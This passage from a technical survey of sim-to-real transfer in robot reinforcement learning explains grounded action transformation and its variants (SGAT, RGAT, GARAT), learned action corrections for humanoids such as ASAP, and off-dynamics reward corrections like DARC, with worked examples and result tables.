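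g(s,a) = (s + 0.6a) − s = 0.6a.

Suppose the reward is highest when the robot moves by 0.3. The grounded simulator changes an action of 0.5 to 0.3, which moves the simulated robot by 0.3, so the policy learns to output 0.5. On the real robot, this action also produces a movement of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. A policy trained without grounding would learn to output 0.3, which would move the real robot by only 0.18.

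Smoothing reduces this accuracy. With α = 0.5, the transformation is 0.8a, the policy learns an action of 0.375, and the real robot moves by 0.225.

Christiano and colleagues leave the simulator as it is and correct the action on the robot instead, here from 0.3 to 0.5, with the same result. The results of the two methods can differ near the limits of the motors. In the uncorrected simulator, full power moves the robot by 1, so a policy may learn to depend on steps of that length. Correcting the action can't make the real robot take such steps, because a step of 1 would require an action of 1.67, which is more than full power. In the grounded simulator, full power moves the robot by 0.6, so the policy learns to do the task within that limit.

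A recent method that corrects the real robot has the same restriction. In *TAM*, Son, Shkurti and colleagues (2026) train a module that adjusts the torques sent to a robot arm so that it moves like an ideal model of itself. They state that if the adjustment needs more torque than the motors can give, some mismatch remains. Within those limits, the advantage over GAT is that the policies need no retraining. With the same weights, the module raised a real arm's success rate from 48 to 76 percent at pushing a box and from 50 to 72 percent at flipping a cube, under two policies trained in different ways.

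### When reality can outdo the simulator

GAT fails in the opposite case, when the real robot can make a movement that no simulated action reproduces. Suppose the real gain is 1.5, the simulated gain is still 1, and actions in both must stay between −1 and 1. The transformation should be g(s,a) = 1.5a, but this exceeds the limit for any action above 0.67. If the simulator clips these actions to 1, then every action from 0.67 to 1 moves the simulated robot by exactly 1. When the robot should move by 1, the policy may learn any action in that range, and the real robot will then move by anything from 1 to 1.5. The search also can't reveal that the real robot can move by more than 1 in a single step.

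Hanna and colleagues state the requirement formally. For every state s and action a that the policy search tries, the simulator must have some action â with

f(s,a) = f_sim(s,â),

where f_sim(s,â) is the state to which â leads in the simulator. This is the feasibility condition from transition matching, with the simulator in the learner's place and the real robot in the demonstrator's.

*What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, a 2026 review, describes structural errors, in which the simulator's equations have the wrong form, as the hardest to correct. One remedy is to replace the faulty part. In a 2019 experiment that the review describes, Hwangbo and colleagues added a learned model of the motors to the simulator of ANYmal, a four-legged robot. Policies trained in that simulator worked on the real robot without further training, even for getting up after a fall. Unlike GAT, this approach requires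 access to the simulator's internals.

### Faster walking on a real NAO

Hanna and colleagues began with a simple task, raising the NAO's arms to 45 degrees without going over. They trained policies in SimSpark and used Gazebo, a more accurate simulator, in place of the real world. When the shoulder joint received a constant command of −15 degrees, it responded at once in SimSpark but much more slowly in Gazebo. Grounding slowed the SimSpark joint, much as 0.6a slows the robot on the line. Policies trained with grounding brought the arms closer to the target.

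The next task used the real robot. The initial policy was a simple walk that didn't move the robot at all, because its feet never overcame the friction of the carpet. The reward in simulation was the distance walked, minus 25 if the robot fell. After training with GAT, the real robot walked 4.95 centimetres on average, compared with 1.3 without grounding. Both distances are tiny, but all five grounded trials improved on the initial policy. Two of the five ungrounded trials never did, and the other three improved only in the first generation of the search, before it had begun to exploit the simulator's errors.

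For the main tests, Hanna and colleagues started from the fastest open-source walk they knew of for the NAO robot, which a team at the University of New South Wales had written for robot soccer. The walk has 15 adjustable parameters, such as the length of a walking cycle and the height of the hips. They tuned these with CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that draws each new generation of parameter sets from around the best ones in the last. Each generation had 150 sets, and they ran each set 20 times in simulation, so ten generations took 30,000 runs.

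The first experiments transferred walks from SimSpark to Gazebo, which made it possible to repeat the whole procedure ten times for each method. One alternative method added random noise to the simulated actions, which encourages policies that can cope with errors of any kind.

| Training in SimSpark | Average gain in speed (%) | Trials with no stable improvement | Average generation of the best walk |
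|---|---|---|---|
| No grounding | 11.1 | 7 of 10 | 1.3 |
| Action noise | 18.9 | 5 of 10 | 6.6 |
| GAT | 22.5 | 1 of 10 | 2.7 |

The difference in failures between GAT and no grounding is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02 by Fisher's exact test), but the one between GAT and action noise could be (p = 0.14). Action noise also came fairly close to GAT in speed, and it needed no data from the target world.

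The original walk reached 19.52 centimetres per second on the real robot. One round of GAT with SimSpark raised this to 26.27, and a second round to 27.97, a total gain of 43.27 percent. One round with Gazebo reached 26.89, so the method doesn't depend on a particular simulator. Hanna and colleagues believed the result was the fastest stable walk on a NAO.

The first round took only 65 runs on the real robot. Fifteen supplied the data for grounding, with a five-minute break after every five to let the motors cool, and the other 50 tested ten candidate walks five times each. The same search on the real robot would have taken 30,000 runs.

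The 43 percent gain is over a handwritten walk, not over a walk learned without grounding, so it combines the effects of grounding and of the search. The trials in Gazebo are better evidence for grounding itself. However, Karnan, Desai and colleagues (2020) report in *Reinforced Grounded Action Transformation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* that training without GAT had produced a highly unstable walk on the real robot.

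### Why grounding holds only near its data

In the Gazebo trials, the best GAT walk usually appeared in the second or third of ten generations. Later walks scored higher in the grounded simulator but lower in Gazebo. Hanna and colleagues explain that the transformation is accurate only for states and actions like those the original policy produced. As the search moves away from that policy, the two models have to extrapolate, and the search begins to exploit their errors as it would the simulator's. Action noise doesn't depend on data from one policy, which may be why the best walks found with it came later.

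On the line, suppose the real robot moves by 0.6a for actions a up to 0.5, but its wheels slip under more power, and at full power it moves by only 0.1. The initial policy always uses actions around 0.4, so the forward model learns 0.6a, which fits every recorded step. A search for speed will raise the action towards 1, where the grounded simulator predicts a step of 0.6. The real robot would move by 0.1, less than the 0.24 it managed at the start. But the search probably tried an action near 0.5 along the way, which would improve on the initial policy. GAT therefore tests the best policy of each generation on the robot instead of assuming the last one is best.

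The next round records new data with the improved policy and fits both models again. Farchy and colleagues had seen the need for this in 2013. After two rounds with the same joint model, their robot walked at 14.6 centimetres per second with shortened steps, and the model no longer matched its movements. Grounding again with the current walk raised the speed to 15.9, but the robot occasionally fell. After another round it walked at 15.6 without falling.

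Hanna and colleagues don't regard the narrow range as a defect. The simulator only has to be accurate near the current policy for the next improvement to work on the robot, and this takes much less data than making it accurate everywhere. However, each correction is specific to one policy, so the robot has to record new data if the designer changes the task or starts from a very different walk.

GAT can also check whether a correction is trustworthy before using it. *Uncertainty-aware Grounded Action Transformation towards Sim-to-Real Transfer for Traffic Signal Control* (Da, Mei and colleagues, 2023) applied GAT to traffic lights, with one traffic simulator for training and another in place of the real world. This version estimates how uncertain each transformed action is and, if the uncertainty is above a threshold, gives the simulator the original action instead. Without grounding, the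 average journey took 47.7 seconds longer in the "real" traffic than in training. The gap was 44.9 seconds with plain GAT and 33.5 when the method rejected uncertain corrections.

That result used a threshold that followed the average uncertainty during training. With a fixed threshold, the gap depended heavily on the value chosen. It was 39.1 seconds at 0.5 but 68.6 seconds at 0.2, much worse than with no grounding.

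Traffic is also a hard case for GAT because its dynamics depend on human behaviour. Hanna and colleagues expected the method to work best where physics governs the dynamics, and less well in cases like this. The tests used simulated drivers, so they can't establish whether it would work with real ones. In a network of traffic lights, what happens at one junction also depends on the signals at nearby junctions. *Joint-Local Grounded Action Transformation* (Turnau, Da and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives each junction its own forward and inverse models, but includes the states and actions of nearby junctions in their inputs. A single model of the whole network would capture all the interactions, but it becomes harder to learn as the network grows.

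### Uneven ground and random outcomes

GAT's forward model predicts one next state for each action. In reality the same action can have several outcomes, and ignoring the less likely ones can change which action is best. Suppose a step near a ledge moves the robot forward nine times in ten and over the edge once in ten. If moving forward gives a reward of 1 and falling gives a reward of −20, the step's average reward is 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, and the robot should stay where it is. A model that predicts only the most likely outcome always predicts a move forward, so in the grounded simulator the step earns 1 every time and the policy learns to take it.

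Desai, Karnan and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Grounded Action Transformation for Robot Learning in Simulation*, have the forward model output a probability distribution. Each time the policy acts, their method, SGAT, draws a next state from this distribution and passes it to the inverse model:

g(s,a) = f_sim⁻¹(s, s̃), with s̃ drawn from f(s,a).

For robots the distribution is a bell curve, and the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each part of the state. Training minimises −log p(s'|s,a) over the recorded real steps. For a single variable this is, up to a constant,

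log σ + (s' − μ)²/(2σ²).

The second term penalises prediction errors, but less when σ is large. The first term stops the network from making σ large everywhere. So SGAT estimates the amount of randomness from data, whereas a designer who adds action noise has to choose it.

A single bell curve would still describe the ledge badly, because it would put much of the probability between the two real outcomes. Desai and colleagues suggest a mixture of several bell curves for such cases. They also assume that the simulator is deterministic. Otherwise, no single action would be certain to produce the state that SGAT has sampled.

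They first tested SGAT on a standard grid problem in which an agent walks along a cliff to a goal. The agent receives a reward of 100 for reaching the goal, -10 for falling, and -0.1 for each step. In the "real" version, the agent sometimes moved in a random direction. The GAT policy always took the shortest path, along the edge, while the SGAT policy behaved as if it had trained in the real version. SGAT earned more reward than GAT at every level of randomness except the two extremes, where either no moves or all moves were random and the methods tied. In simulated robot tasks, SGAT's advantage over GAT grew as the target environment became noisier. Adding action noise worked well in these tasks only when the amount of noise happened to suit the target.

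To test on the real NAO, the team put foam packing material under the turf of a robot soccer field. The original walk fell every time on this surface. The table gives the results of ten walks with the best policy from each round.

| Method | Speed after round 1 (cm/s) | Falls | Speed after round 2 (cm/s) | Falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 15.7 | 6 of 10 | 18.5 | 10 of 10 |
| SGAT | 16.9 | 0 of 10 | 18.0 | 1 of 10 |

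The second round of GAT gained speed by making the robot lean forward, which works as long as every step lands as predicted. The SGAT walk took shorter steps and stayed upright. Each row comes from one training run, so all ten falls belong to a single GAT policy, and another run might have produced a steadier one. Still, the two walks differ as the theory predicts. On flat ground the two methods produced very similar policies, and Desai and colleagues recommend SGAT as the default because nobody can know in advance how random a real environment will be.

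### Training the transformation by reinforcement learning

Besides randomness, compounding errors cause trouble in GAT. The inverse model takes the forward model's output as its input, so errors in the two models compound. Karnan and colleagues showed this by using the same simulated pendulum as both the simulator and the "real" world. There was nothing to correct, so g should have returned every action unchanged, but GAT's transformed actions were scattered widely around the right values.

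In their version, RGAT, a single network learns the transformation by trial and error. It receives s and a and outputs a change Δa, and the simulator then executes a + Δa. The network's reward for the step is

−‖f(s,a) − s'‖²,

where f(s,a) is the state that the forward model predicts for the real robot and s' is the state that the simulator actually reached. In the example with a real gain of 0.6, the action 0.5 should move the robot from 0 to 0.3. If Δa is zero, the simulated robot lands at 0.5 and the reward is −0.04. If Δa is −0.2, it lands at 0.3 and the reward is zero, the highest possible.

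RGAT needs no inverse model, because running the simulator shows what each transformed action does. Learning the change to each action is also easier when the simulator is already fairly realistic, since the correct change is then close to zero. In the pendulum test, RGAT's transformed actions stayed much closer to the originals than GAT's.

Training now alternates between two reinforcement learning problems. One phase trains the transformation to make the simulator realistic while the policy stays fixed, and the other trains the policy on the designer's task reward while the transformation stays fixed. Karnan and colleagues had to limit how much the transformation could change in each round, because the policy often failed to learn after a large change. The transformation is also trained on later rewards, with a discount factor of 0.99, so it can learn to allow a small error now if this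 keeps the simulated run closer to the real one afterwards. GAT can't do this because it fits each step separately.

The gain in precision matters most for large policies. The NAO's walk had only 15 parameters, while a neural network has thousands, which gives the policy search many more ways to exploit a faulty transformation. On a pendulum with a different mass from the simulated one, GAT and RGAT did equally well when the policy was a network with a single layer of four units. With two layers of 64 units, the policy trained with GAT failed to transfer, but the one trained with RGAT came close to the best possible return.

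They then made the "real" Hopper's torso 27 percent heavier than the simulated one and the "real" Half-Cheetah's 15 percent heavier. GAT and RGAT each received 50 trajectories from the target world in each round. On Hopper, GAT barely improved on a policy trained without grounding, while RGAT matched a policy trained directly in the target world after only three rounds. On Half-Cheetah, both methods eventually matched the policy trained in the target world, but RGAT did so sooner.

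Karnan and colleagues didn't test RGAT on a physical robot, and a heavier torso is a simpler mismatch than carpet and worn gears. Like GAT, RGAT can't reproduce a real step that no simulated action can produce, and its forward model learns from the current policy's data, so the correction must be updated as the policy changes. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) lists another method in this line, GARAT, which trains the action transformation adversarially and explicitly treats the task as imitation from observation.

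## Learned action corrections as imitation, from GARAT to humanoid robots

RGAT learns its corrections by trial and error but still evaluates them with a forward model of the real robot, so errors in that model end up in the simulator. Desai, Karnan and colleagues (2020) removed the need for this model in *An Imitation from Observation Approach to Transfer Learning with Dynamics Mismatch*. They showed that learning an action transformation is a state-only imitation problem, so adversarial methods for such problems can solve it.

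### The transformation as a learner

Suppose the robot's policy π stays fixed while the transformation trains. Three substitutions turn the task into imitation:

- The state becomes the pair x = (s,a), the robot's state together with the action its policy has just chosen.
- The policy becomes the transformation π_g(ã|s,a), which receives this pair and picks the action ã that goes to the simulator.
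- The demonstrations are runs of the real robot, written as sequences of pairs.

Once the transformation has picked ã, the simulator moves to s' and the robot's policy chooses its next action a'. The next pair x' = (s',a') therefore has probability

P(x'|x,ã) = P_sim(s'|s,ã) π(a'|s').

The demonstrations count as state-only because the real robot executed action a directly, and nobody recorded ã, the command that would have had the same effect in the simulator.

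On the line, suppose the simulator has a gain of 1, the real robot has a gain of 0.6, and the policy always outputs 0.5. The real recording is then (0, 0.5), (0.3, 0.5), (0.6, 0.5). To reproduce it in the simulator, the transformation has to output ã = 0.3 at every step, an action that isn't in the recording.

With the transformation in place, the simulator's dynamics become an average over the transformed actions:

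P_g(s'|s,a) = Σ_ã P_sim(s'|s,ã) π_g(ã|s,a).

A random transformation can therefore reproduce random outcomes, such as an occasional fall near a ledge, but it can't make a noisy simulator deterministic, because a random mixture of noisy outcomes is still noisy.

### Theorem 1

Desai and colleagues begin with a version based on reward inference. Let ρ_g(s,a,s') be how often each combination of state, action and next state occurs in the grounded simulator, and ρ_real(s,a,s') how often it occurs on the real robot, both under the policy π. The first step infers a cost c that is low for real transitions and high for whatever the transformation can produce:

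c* = argmax over c: −ψ(c) + (min over π_g: E_g[c]) − E_real[c].

E_g and E_real are averages over the grounded and real transitions, and ψ(c) is a penalty that keeps the cost from overfitting the recording. The second step uses reinforcement learning to find the transformation with the lowest average cost under c*.

According to Theorem 1, these two steps produce the same ρ_g as a single minimisation,

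min over π_g: ψ*(ρ_g − ρ_real),

where ψ*(ρ_g − ρ_real) = max over c: E_g[c] − E_real[c] − ψ(c).

The function ψ* measures how far apart the two distributions are. It is the largest value, over all cost functions c, of the difference in average cost minus the penalty on c. In the proof, the best cost and the best transformation form a saddle point, so the maximum and minimum can be taken in either order. The designer can match the distributions directly without first finding the cost function, as Ho and Ermon did with the reward in GAIL.

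The derivation assumes that some transformation reproduces the real dynamics exactly, with P_g(s'|s,a) = P_real(s'|s,a) for every state and action. The match matters for the task because only one set of dynamics produces a given ρ_g under a fixed policy, and two worlds with the same dynamics and reward have the same best policy.

Like GAT's assumption, this one fails when the real robot can make a movement that no simulated action reproduces. The uniqueness result is also limited in practice, because a match between ρ_g and ρ_real shows only that the dynamics agree for the states and actions that the policy tries. This correction is therefore as local as GAT's.

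### GARAT and its tests

For the penalty ψ, Desai and colleagues adopt one similar to GAIL's, which turns the problem into

min over π_g, max over D: E_g[log D(s,a,s')] + E_real[log(1 − D(s,a,s'))].

This is GAIfO's objective with the robot's action as an extra input. The resulting method is called generative adversarial reinforced action transformation, or GARAT:

1. A policy trained in the unmodified simulator runs in the target world, which supplies the demonstrations.
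2. The same policy runs in the grounded simulator.
3. The discriminator trains to tell the two sets of transitions apart.
4. The transformation takes a reinforcement learning step with the reward −log D(s,a,s'). Steps 2 to 4 repeat many times with the same demonstrations.
5. The policy trains again in the grounded simulator. If it still does badly in the target world, the loop starts again.

When the target was a heavier version of a simulated pendulum, GARAT's grounded simulator had a lower average error per step than GAT's. In most transfer tests, GARAT used a few thousand target transitions to match a policy trained on a million. It also beat GAT and two methods that train policies to withstand disturbances, except on a Hopper with high friction, where most methods did well. On Walker and on an Ant under doubled gravity, only GARAT transferred a competent policy.

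The most realistic test used a simulator that engineers had carefully fitted to the real Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, as the target environment. GARAT reached over 80 percent of the best possible performance with 1,000 target transitions, while GAT reached at most 50 percent with 10,000. Because the target was simulated, this result doesn't show how well GARAT works with worn motors or noisy sensors.

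### From a video to a humanoid's movements

Physical humanoids provide that kind of test. In *ASAP*, Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained a Unitree G1, which is 1.35 metres tall, to copy athletic movements from videos of people. In this work, the robot imitates a person and the simulator imitates the robot.

The person's movements must first be converted into movements for the robot, whose body has different proportions and joints. This step is called retargeting. Software reconstructs the person's motion in 3D from the video. A simulated human then tries to perform it, and Gao and colleagues discard any motion it can't perform, since reconstruction errors can make a motion physically impossible. Next they adjust the human model's proportions until 12 of its body parts line up with the robot's, and then change its pose so that those parts stay close throughout the motion. The simulation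 tests motions on a human body, so it doesn't guarantee that the robot's motors can produce them.

A tracking policy then learns to follow the retargeted motion in simulation. It receives recent sensor readings and a number φ that rises from 0 at the start of the motion to 1 at the end, and it outputs a target angle for each of 23 joints. The reward depends on how closely the robot's body parts and joints follow the reference. An episode ends if the robot strays from the reference by more than a set limit, which tightens from 1.5 to 0.3 metres during training. The loose initial limit is necessary for jumps, because a policy that keeps failing its landings learns to stay on the ground.

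### ASAP's four stages

1. Pre-train and record: the tracking policies run on the real robot, while motion capture cameras and onboard sensors record its states.
2. Learn the correction: the simulator starts from a recorded real state and replays the recorded actions. A network π_Δ(s,a), the delta-action model, adds a correction to each one. Reinforcement learning rewards it for keeping the simulated robot close to the recorded one and penalises large corrections.
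3. Fine-tune: the correction stays fixed, and the tracking policy continues training in a simulator with the dynamics s' = f_sim(s, a + π_Δ(s,a)).
4. Deploy: the fine-tuned policy runs on the real robot without the correction.

If the simulated motors are too strong, for example, the network learns to weaken the leg commands until the simulated robot, like the real one, fails to jump. The policy then has to find a way to jump with weaker motors.

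The additive form is no more restrictive than GAT's composed one, f_sim⁻¹(s, f(s,a)), because any transformation g(s,a) equals a plus the correction g(s,a) − a. For example, if the real gain is 0.6 and the simulated gain is 1, GAT's transformation is 0.6a and ASAP's correction is −0.4a. But GAT fits two models to single steps and chains them, while ASAP trains one network on replays that last many steps, so the network also learns from the later effects of each correction. RGAT's correction is also additive, but it is trained to reach a state predicted by a model, whereas ASAP's is trained to match the state the real robot reached.

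The penalty on large corrections works somewhat like GAT's smoothing. Errors fell as Gao and colleagues raised the penalty's weight to 0.1, but above that the replays became less accurate.

### Replay error and tracking error

Gao and colleagues first used two other simulators, IsaacSim and Genesis, in place of the real world. They replayed recorded actions in the training simulator and measured how far the body parts ended up from their recorded positions. The table gives the average error in millimetres.

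| Correction | IsaacSim, 0.25 s | IsaacSim, 0.5 s | IsaacSim, 1 s | Genesis, 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5 | 33.3 | 80.8 | 82.5 |
| Fitted physical parameters | 19.4 | 32.1 | 77.6 | 76.5 |
| Added to the next state | 24.4 | 36.5 | 68.1 | 50.2 |
| Added to the action (ASAP) | 19.9 | 26.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 |

ASAP's advantage comes from keeping errors from building up. In IsaacSim, it was no better than no correction after a quarter of a second, but after a full second it had cut the error by 53 percent.

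A correction to the next state is more flexible than a correction to the action, since it can describe a transition that no action could produce. It reproduced the body's pose relative to the pelvis slightly better than ASAP did. But policies fine-tuned with it completed only two thirds of the hardest motions in IsaacSim, while those fine-tuned with ASAP completed them all. Gao and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. An action correction is probably less prone to overfitting because every corrected step still has to obey the simulator's physics.

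Fine-tuning might seem unnecessary once the correction is known. If π̂ is a policy that works in the uncorrected simulator, one can look for real actions that satisfy

π(s) = π̂(s) − π_Δ(s, π(s)).

On the line, with π̂ = 0.3 and a correction of −0.4a, the equation becomes a = 0.3 + 0.4a, whose solution is the correct action, 0.5. On the humanoid, both ways of solving the equation led to larger errors than using no correction. Both methods match one step at a time and lead to states where the correction is unreliable, while fine-tuning lets the policy adapt its whole movement.

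Adding moderate random noise during fine-tuning is a simpler alternative that also improved tracking in Genesis. Even at the best noise level, the error was at least 150 millimetres, compared with 126 for ASAP. Uniform noise is the same for all joints, but the learned corrections were largest at the ankles and knees and differed between left and right.

### Two broken robots

In simulation, learning a correction for all 23 joints required more than 400 recorded motions. Collecting that many on the real robot was impractical because jumps and kicks overheated the motors, and two G1 robots broke. Gao and colleagues therefore recorded 100 motions and corrected only the four ankle joints, where a mechanical linkage makes the simulator especially inaccurate.

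Even this partial correction reduced the real robot's average position error, from 61.2 to 50.2 millimetres (18 percent) on a kick that was among the recorded motions and from 159 to 112 millimetres (30 percent) on a one-legged balancing pose that had not been recorded. Gao and colleagues compared the robot's tracking for only these two motions before and after fine-tuning. They didn't include the rival corrections from the simulated tests, so the comparison can't show that ASAP is the best way to use such data.

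### One correction for many motions

The improvement on the unseen pose suggests that a correction can describe the robot and not just the recorded movements. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *From Experts to a Generalist*, found limits to this generalization. They sorted about 8,000 human motions into six clusters, such as jumping, slow walking and standing with arm movements. For each cluster, they trained a tracking policy, recorded it on a real G1 and learned a separate correction. They compared these corrections with a single one learned from all the real data. The table gives success rates in percent.

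| Cluster | No correction | One shared correction | Separate correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumping | 59.6 | 50.7 | 68.9 |
| Standing, mostly arm movement | 64.1 | 75.9 | 77.3 |
| Slow walking | 15.7 | 42.3 | 56.5 |

The shared correction made jumping worse. Wang and colleagues explain that the size of the correction varies between clusters, and that the ankle correction is about twice as large in fast walking as in standing. However, they measured success in MuJoCo, a simulator they consider closer to reality than the one used for training. Their evidence from the real robot is a sidestep that failed at first and became smooth after two rounds of correction.

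Son and colleagues object more broadly that GAT, ASAP and similar methods usually tie the correction to one policy's type of action, one task objective or one data-collection loop, so changing the policy may require new data or retraining. Their torque module corrects the real robot rather than the simulator. It avoids the problem by working below the policy and learning from simulated robots with randomised physics. In a test where a real arm moved a ball between targets on a plate, the module raised the average number of targets reached in 15 seconds from 8.8 to 13.6. With an unknown one-kilogram load, it cut the arm's tracking error from 6.04 to 1.29 centimetres. But it needs direct access to the motor torques, and it may treat unfamiliar contact forces as faults in the robot.

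Corrections inside the simulator can also be reused. In *Contact-UAN*, Fey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a correction on 6.5 minutes of a real G1 walking, then used it to train policies for other tasks. Compared with policies trained without it, the running policy used 20 percent less torque at similar speeds, and a policy for pulling with a set force had a 43 percent smaller error. When they trained the robot to jump higher, the policy with the correction landed stably, while the one without it failed on landing.

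The correction probably carries over because its inputs are limited. For each joint, the network receives only the last 60 milliseconds of that joint's velocity and distance from its target, and joints with the same type of motor share a network. The network can learn how a motor responds under load, but it receives little information about which movement the robot is performing. ASAP's network, by contrast, receives the state of the whole body. However, the gains may not all come from the correction, because only the policies without it were trained with randomised robot physics, which can make behaviour overcautious.

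Fey and colleagues also do without motion capture, which ASAP requires. Replays that involve ground contact then need a very accurate starting position, because raising the simulated body by two millimetres roughly halves the force on its feet. The network could learn to compensate for a bad starting position instead of a motor error. To prevent this, a separate model uses the robot's sensor readings to estimate a foot position that gives the right forces. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) instead fits corrections for legged robots by comparing distributions of onboard sensor readings, which is closer to GARAT's approach.

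### Corrections that invalidate each other

Turnau and colleagues' joint-local method for networks of traffic lights computes each junction's correction assuming that the neighbouring signals keep their original actions. If those actions change at the same time, the corrections may be wrong.

Turnau and colleagues tried two remedies. One corrects neighbouring junctions in alternate rounds of training, and the other corrects each junction at random, with a probability of one divided by the number of junctions. They tested both on three junctions in simulated rain, with a second traffic simulator as the "real" world. The average journey took 310 seconds without grounding, 277 when each junction had its own GAT models that did not account for its neighbours, 266 with alternation and 263 with random correction. In a separate test, correcting each junction 80 percent of the time gave 298 seconds,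 so correcting more often was not better. The grounded results come from the training round that did best in the "real" simulator, which biases the comparison with the ungrounded policy in their favour.

### Humanoids without a corrected simulator

Some recent humanoid controllers don't correct the simulator's actions. *BFM-Zero* (2025) trains with randomised dynamics. Over six motions, its tracking error was 42 percent higher on the real robot than in a randomised simulator, but the difference was less than one degree per joint. Randomisation may be enough for moderate movements like its walks and dances. *SENTINEL* (2025) also trains a small network to add corrections, but it does so in a randomised simulator and keeps the network active on the real robot to adjust each action.

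*HumanoidNDM* (2026) replaces the simulator during fine-tuning with a neural network that predicts the real robot's next state. It trains the policy by backpropagating the tracking error through these predictions. Because the network outputs the next state directly, the method doesn't need to find a simulated action that reproduces each real step. It also works without motion capture. To collect varied data safely, it adds slow, smooth changes to the reference motion, since random noise in the actions would make a real robot shake.

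In simulated tests with added weight, weaker joint control or low friction, *HumanoidNDM* reduced the average position error of the body parts by 30 percent, compared with 23 percent for ASAP. It reduced the rotation error by 47 percent, compared with 27 percent for ASAP. Each method received 200 recorded runs. That may have been too few for ASAP, which needed more than 400 motions for a whole-body correction in its own tests, but a method that needs less data also puts less strain on the robot. On a real G1, *HumanoidNDM* adapted policies to weights on the calves, a bucket of water in one hand and a damaged arm motor.

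## Penalising behaviour where the two dynamics disagree

GARAT and ASAP change a simulator so that it responds more like the real robot. A designer can instead leave the simulator alone and change the learner's reward. For example, if the simulated robot has a working knee and the real one doesn't, the designer can penalise the learner for relying on the knee. Off-dynamics learning is based on this idea. It uses data from one set of dynamics, the source, to train a policy for another, the target, and adjusts the training signal to account for the difference between them.

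The target is always the environment where the policy has to work. In most papers, the source is the environment where the learner practises, but in DYNAIL, an imitation method, the source is the demonstrator's environment and the learner practises in the target.

### A correction from two classifiers

*Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method called DARC. The learner practises mostly in the source, which is a simulator or an intact robot, and collects only a little experience in the target, which might be the same robot with a broken joint. The designer supplies a reward r, which is the same in both.

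DARC starts from the runs one would like to see in the target, which follow the target's dynamics and earn a high reward:

p(τ) ∝ p(s₀) ∏ₜ P_target(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ) exp(r(sₜ,aₜ)).

Practice in the source produces runs with the distribution

q(τ) = p(s₀) ∏ₜ P_source(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ) π(aₜ|sₜ).

The learner should make q resemble p, so DARC minimises KL[q ‖ p], the average of log q − log p over the practice runs. The starting-state terms cancel, which leaves

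KL[q ‖ p] = −E_q Σₜ [r − log π(aₜ|sₜ) + Δr] + constant,

Δr(s,a,s') = log P_target(s'|s,a) − log P_source(s'|s,a).

Minimising the divergence therefore means ordinary maximum-entropy reinforcement learning in the source, with the reward r + Δr instead of r.

Suppose a transition has probability 0.8 in the source and 0.2 in the target. Its correction is log(0.2/0.8) = −1.39. If the action's only other outcome has probability 0.2 in the source and 0.8 in the target, that outcome earns a bonus of 1.39. The bonus occurs less often in the source, so the action's average correction there is 0.8 × (−1.39) + 0.2 × 1.39 = −0.83. In general, this average is −KL[P_source ‖ P_target], which is never positive, so the correction never raises an action's average reward, however the two dynamics differ.

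Computing Δr directly would take a model of each set of dynamics, which is hard to learn for a body like Ant with its 111 state variables. DARC trains two classifiers instead. Both estimate the probability that data came from the target, one from (s,a,s') and the other from (s,a) alone. By Bayes' rule,

P(target|s,a,s') / P(source|s,a,s') = [P_target(s'|s,a) / P_source(s'|s,a)] · [P(target|s,a) / P(source|s,a)].

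Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

Δr = log [P(target|s,a,s') / P(source|s,a,s')] − log [P(target|s,a) / P(source|s,a)].

The correction is the change in the log-odds of the target once the next state is known. If the data contain a certain state-action pair ten times as often from the source as from the target, the odds of the target are 1 to 10 before the next state is known. If the next state has probability 0.8 in the source and 0.2 in the target, the odds become 0.2 to 8, or 1 to 40, and the log-odds again change by −1.39. The first classifier alone would give log(1/40) = −3.69, mostly because the learner practises more in the source. In tests, DARC did much worse without the second classifier.

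### When the best target policy also works in the source

In three of Eysenbach and colleagues' four main tests, the source was an intact simulated robot and the target was the same robot with a joint that ignored commands. In the fourth, the simulated robot Half-Cheetah earned reward for running in either direction, but in the target there was a wall behind the robot. On three of the four tasks, DARC matched or beat reinforcement learning done entirely in the target, while using a fifth to a tenth as much target experience. But on two of the broken robots, training in the source and then fine-tuning in the target worked about as well as DARC.

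The correction can also produce useful behaviour without a task reward. A simulated humanoid practised in episodes that always lasted 300 steps, while episodes in the target ended as soon as it fell. With the task reward set to zero, DARC still learned to stay upright for nearly the whole episode, because the correction penalised continuing after a fall, which was impossible in the target.

Another test shows why the classifiers need the action. In one cell of a grid, "up" and "down" had opposite effects in the two worlds. The data came from a random policy, so each move from one state to the next was equally common in both worlds, and only the action could distinguish them. DARC succeeded in 80 percent of trials, while MATL, an older method whose classifier doesn't take the action as input, succeeded in none.

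DARC's guarantee is

J(π_DARC) ≥ J(π*) − 4R_max √(ε/2),

where J is the return in the target, including a bonus for randomness, π* is the best policy there, and R_max is the highest such return of any run. The number ε limits the total KL divergence between the two dynamics over an episode. At ε = 0.02, the bound allows a shortfall of 40 percent of R_max, and at 0.125 it allows all of it. The guarantee is informative only for policies that hardly ever meet a disagreement, and it assumes that π* earns a similar return in the source.

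DARC also assumes that any transition the target can produce from a given action is possible in the source after the same action. GAT requires only that some simulated action produce the same result. If the simulator on the line has a gain of 1 and the real robot a gain of 0.6, GAT's assumption holds but DARC's fails, because every action except 0 leads to a different place in the simulator than on the robot, and the exact correction for each of those actions is minus infinity.

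Noise reduces this problem, and Eysenbach and colleagues name insufficient randomness in the source as their method's main limitation. If every step on the line has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average penalty for an action a is (0.4a)²/(2 × 0.1²) = 8a². The penalty is 2 for an action of 0.5 and 5.6 for the action of 0.83 that the real robot needs. The correction therefore pushes the learner towards weak actions when it needs stronger ones. Penalties suit mismatches such as a wall or a broken joint, which leave some ways of doing the task unaffected, but a weak motor affects all of them.

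### DYNAIL: the correction without a known reward

DARC needs a reward. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamics Adapted Imitation Learning*, a different team from SAIL's, replace it with demonstrations. In their method, DYNAIL, the source is the demonstrator's environment, which the learner can't enter, and the target is the learner's own. The learner should produce runs in the target that would have been likely for the demonstrator in the source. Minimising the corresponding divergence gives the objective

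max over π: E Σₜ [r_θ − η log π(aₜ|sₜ) + ηΦ],

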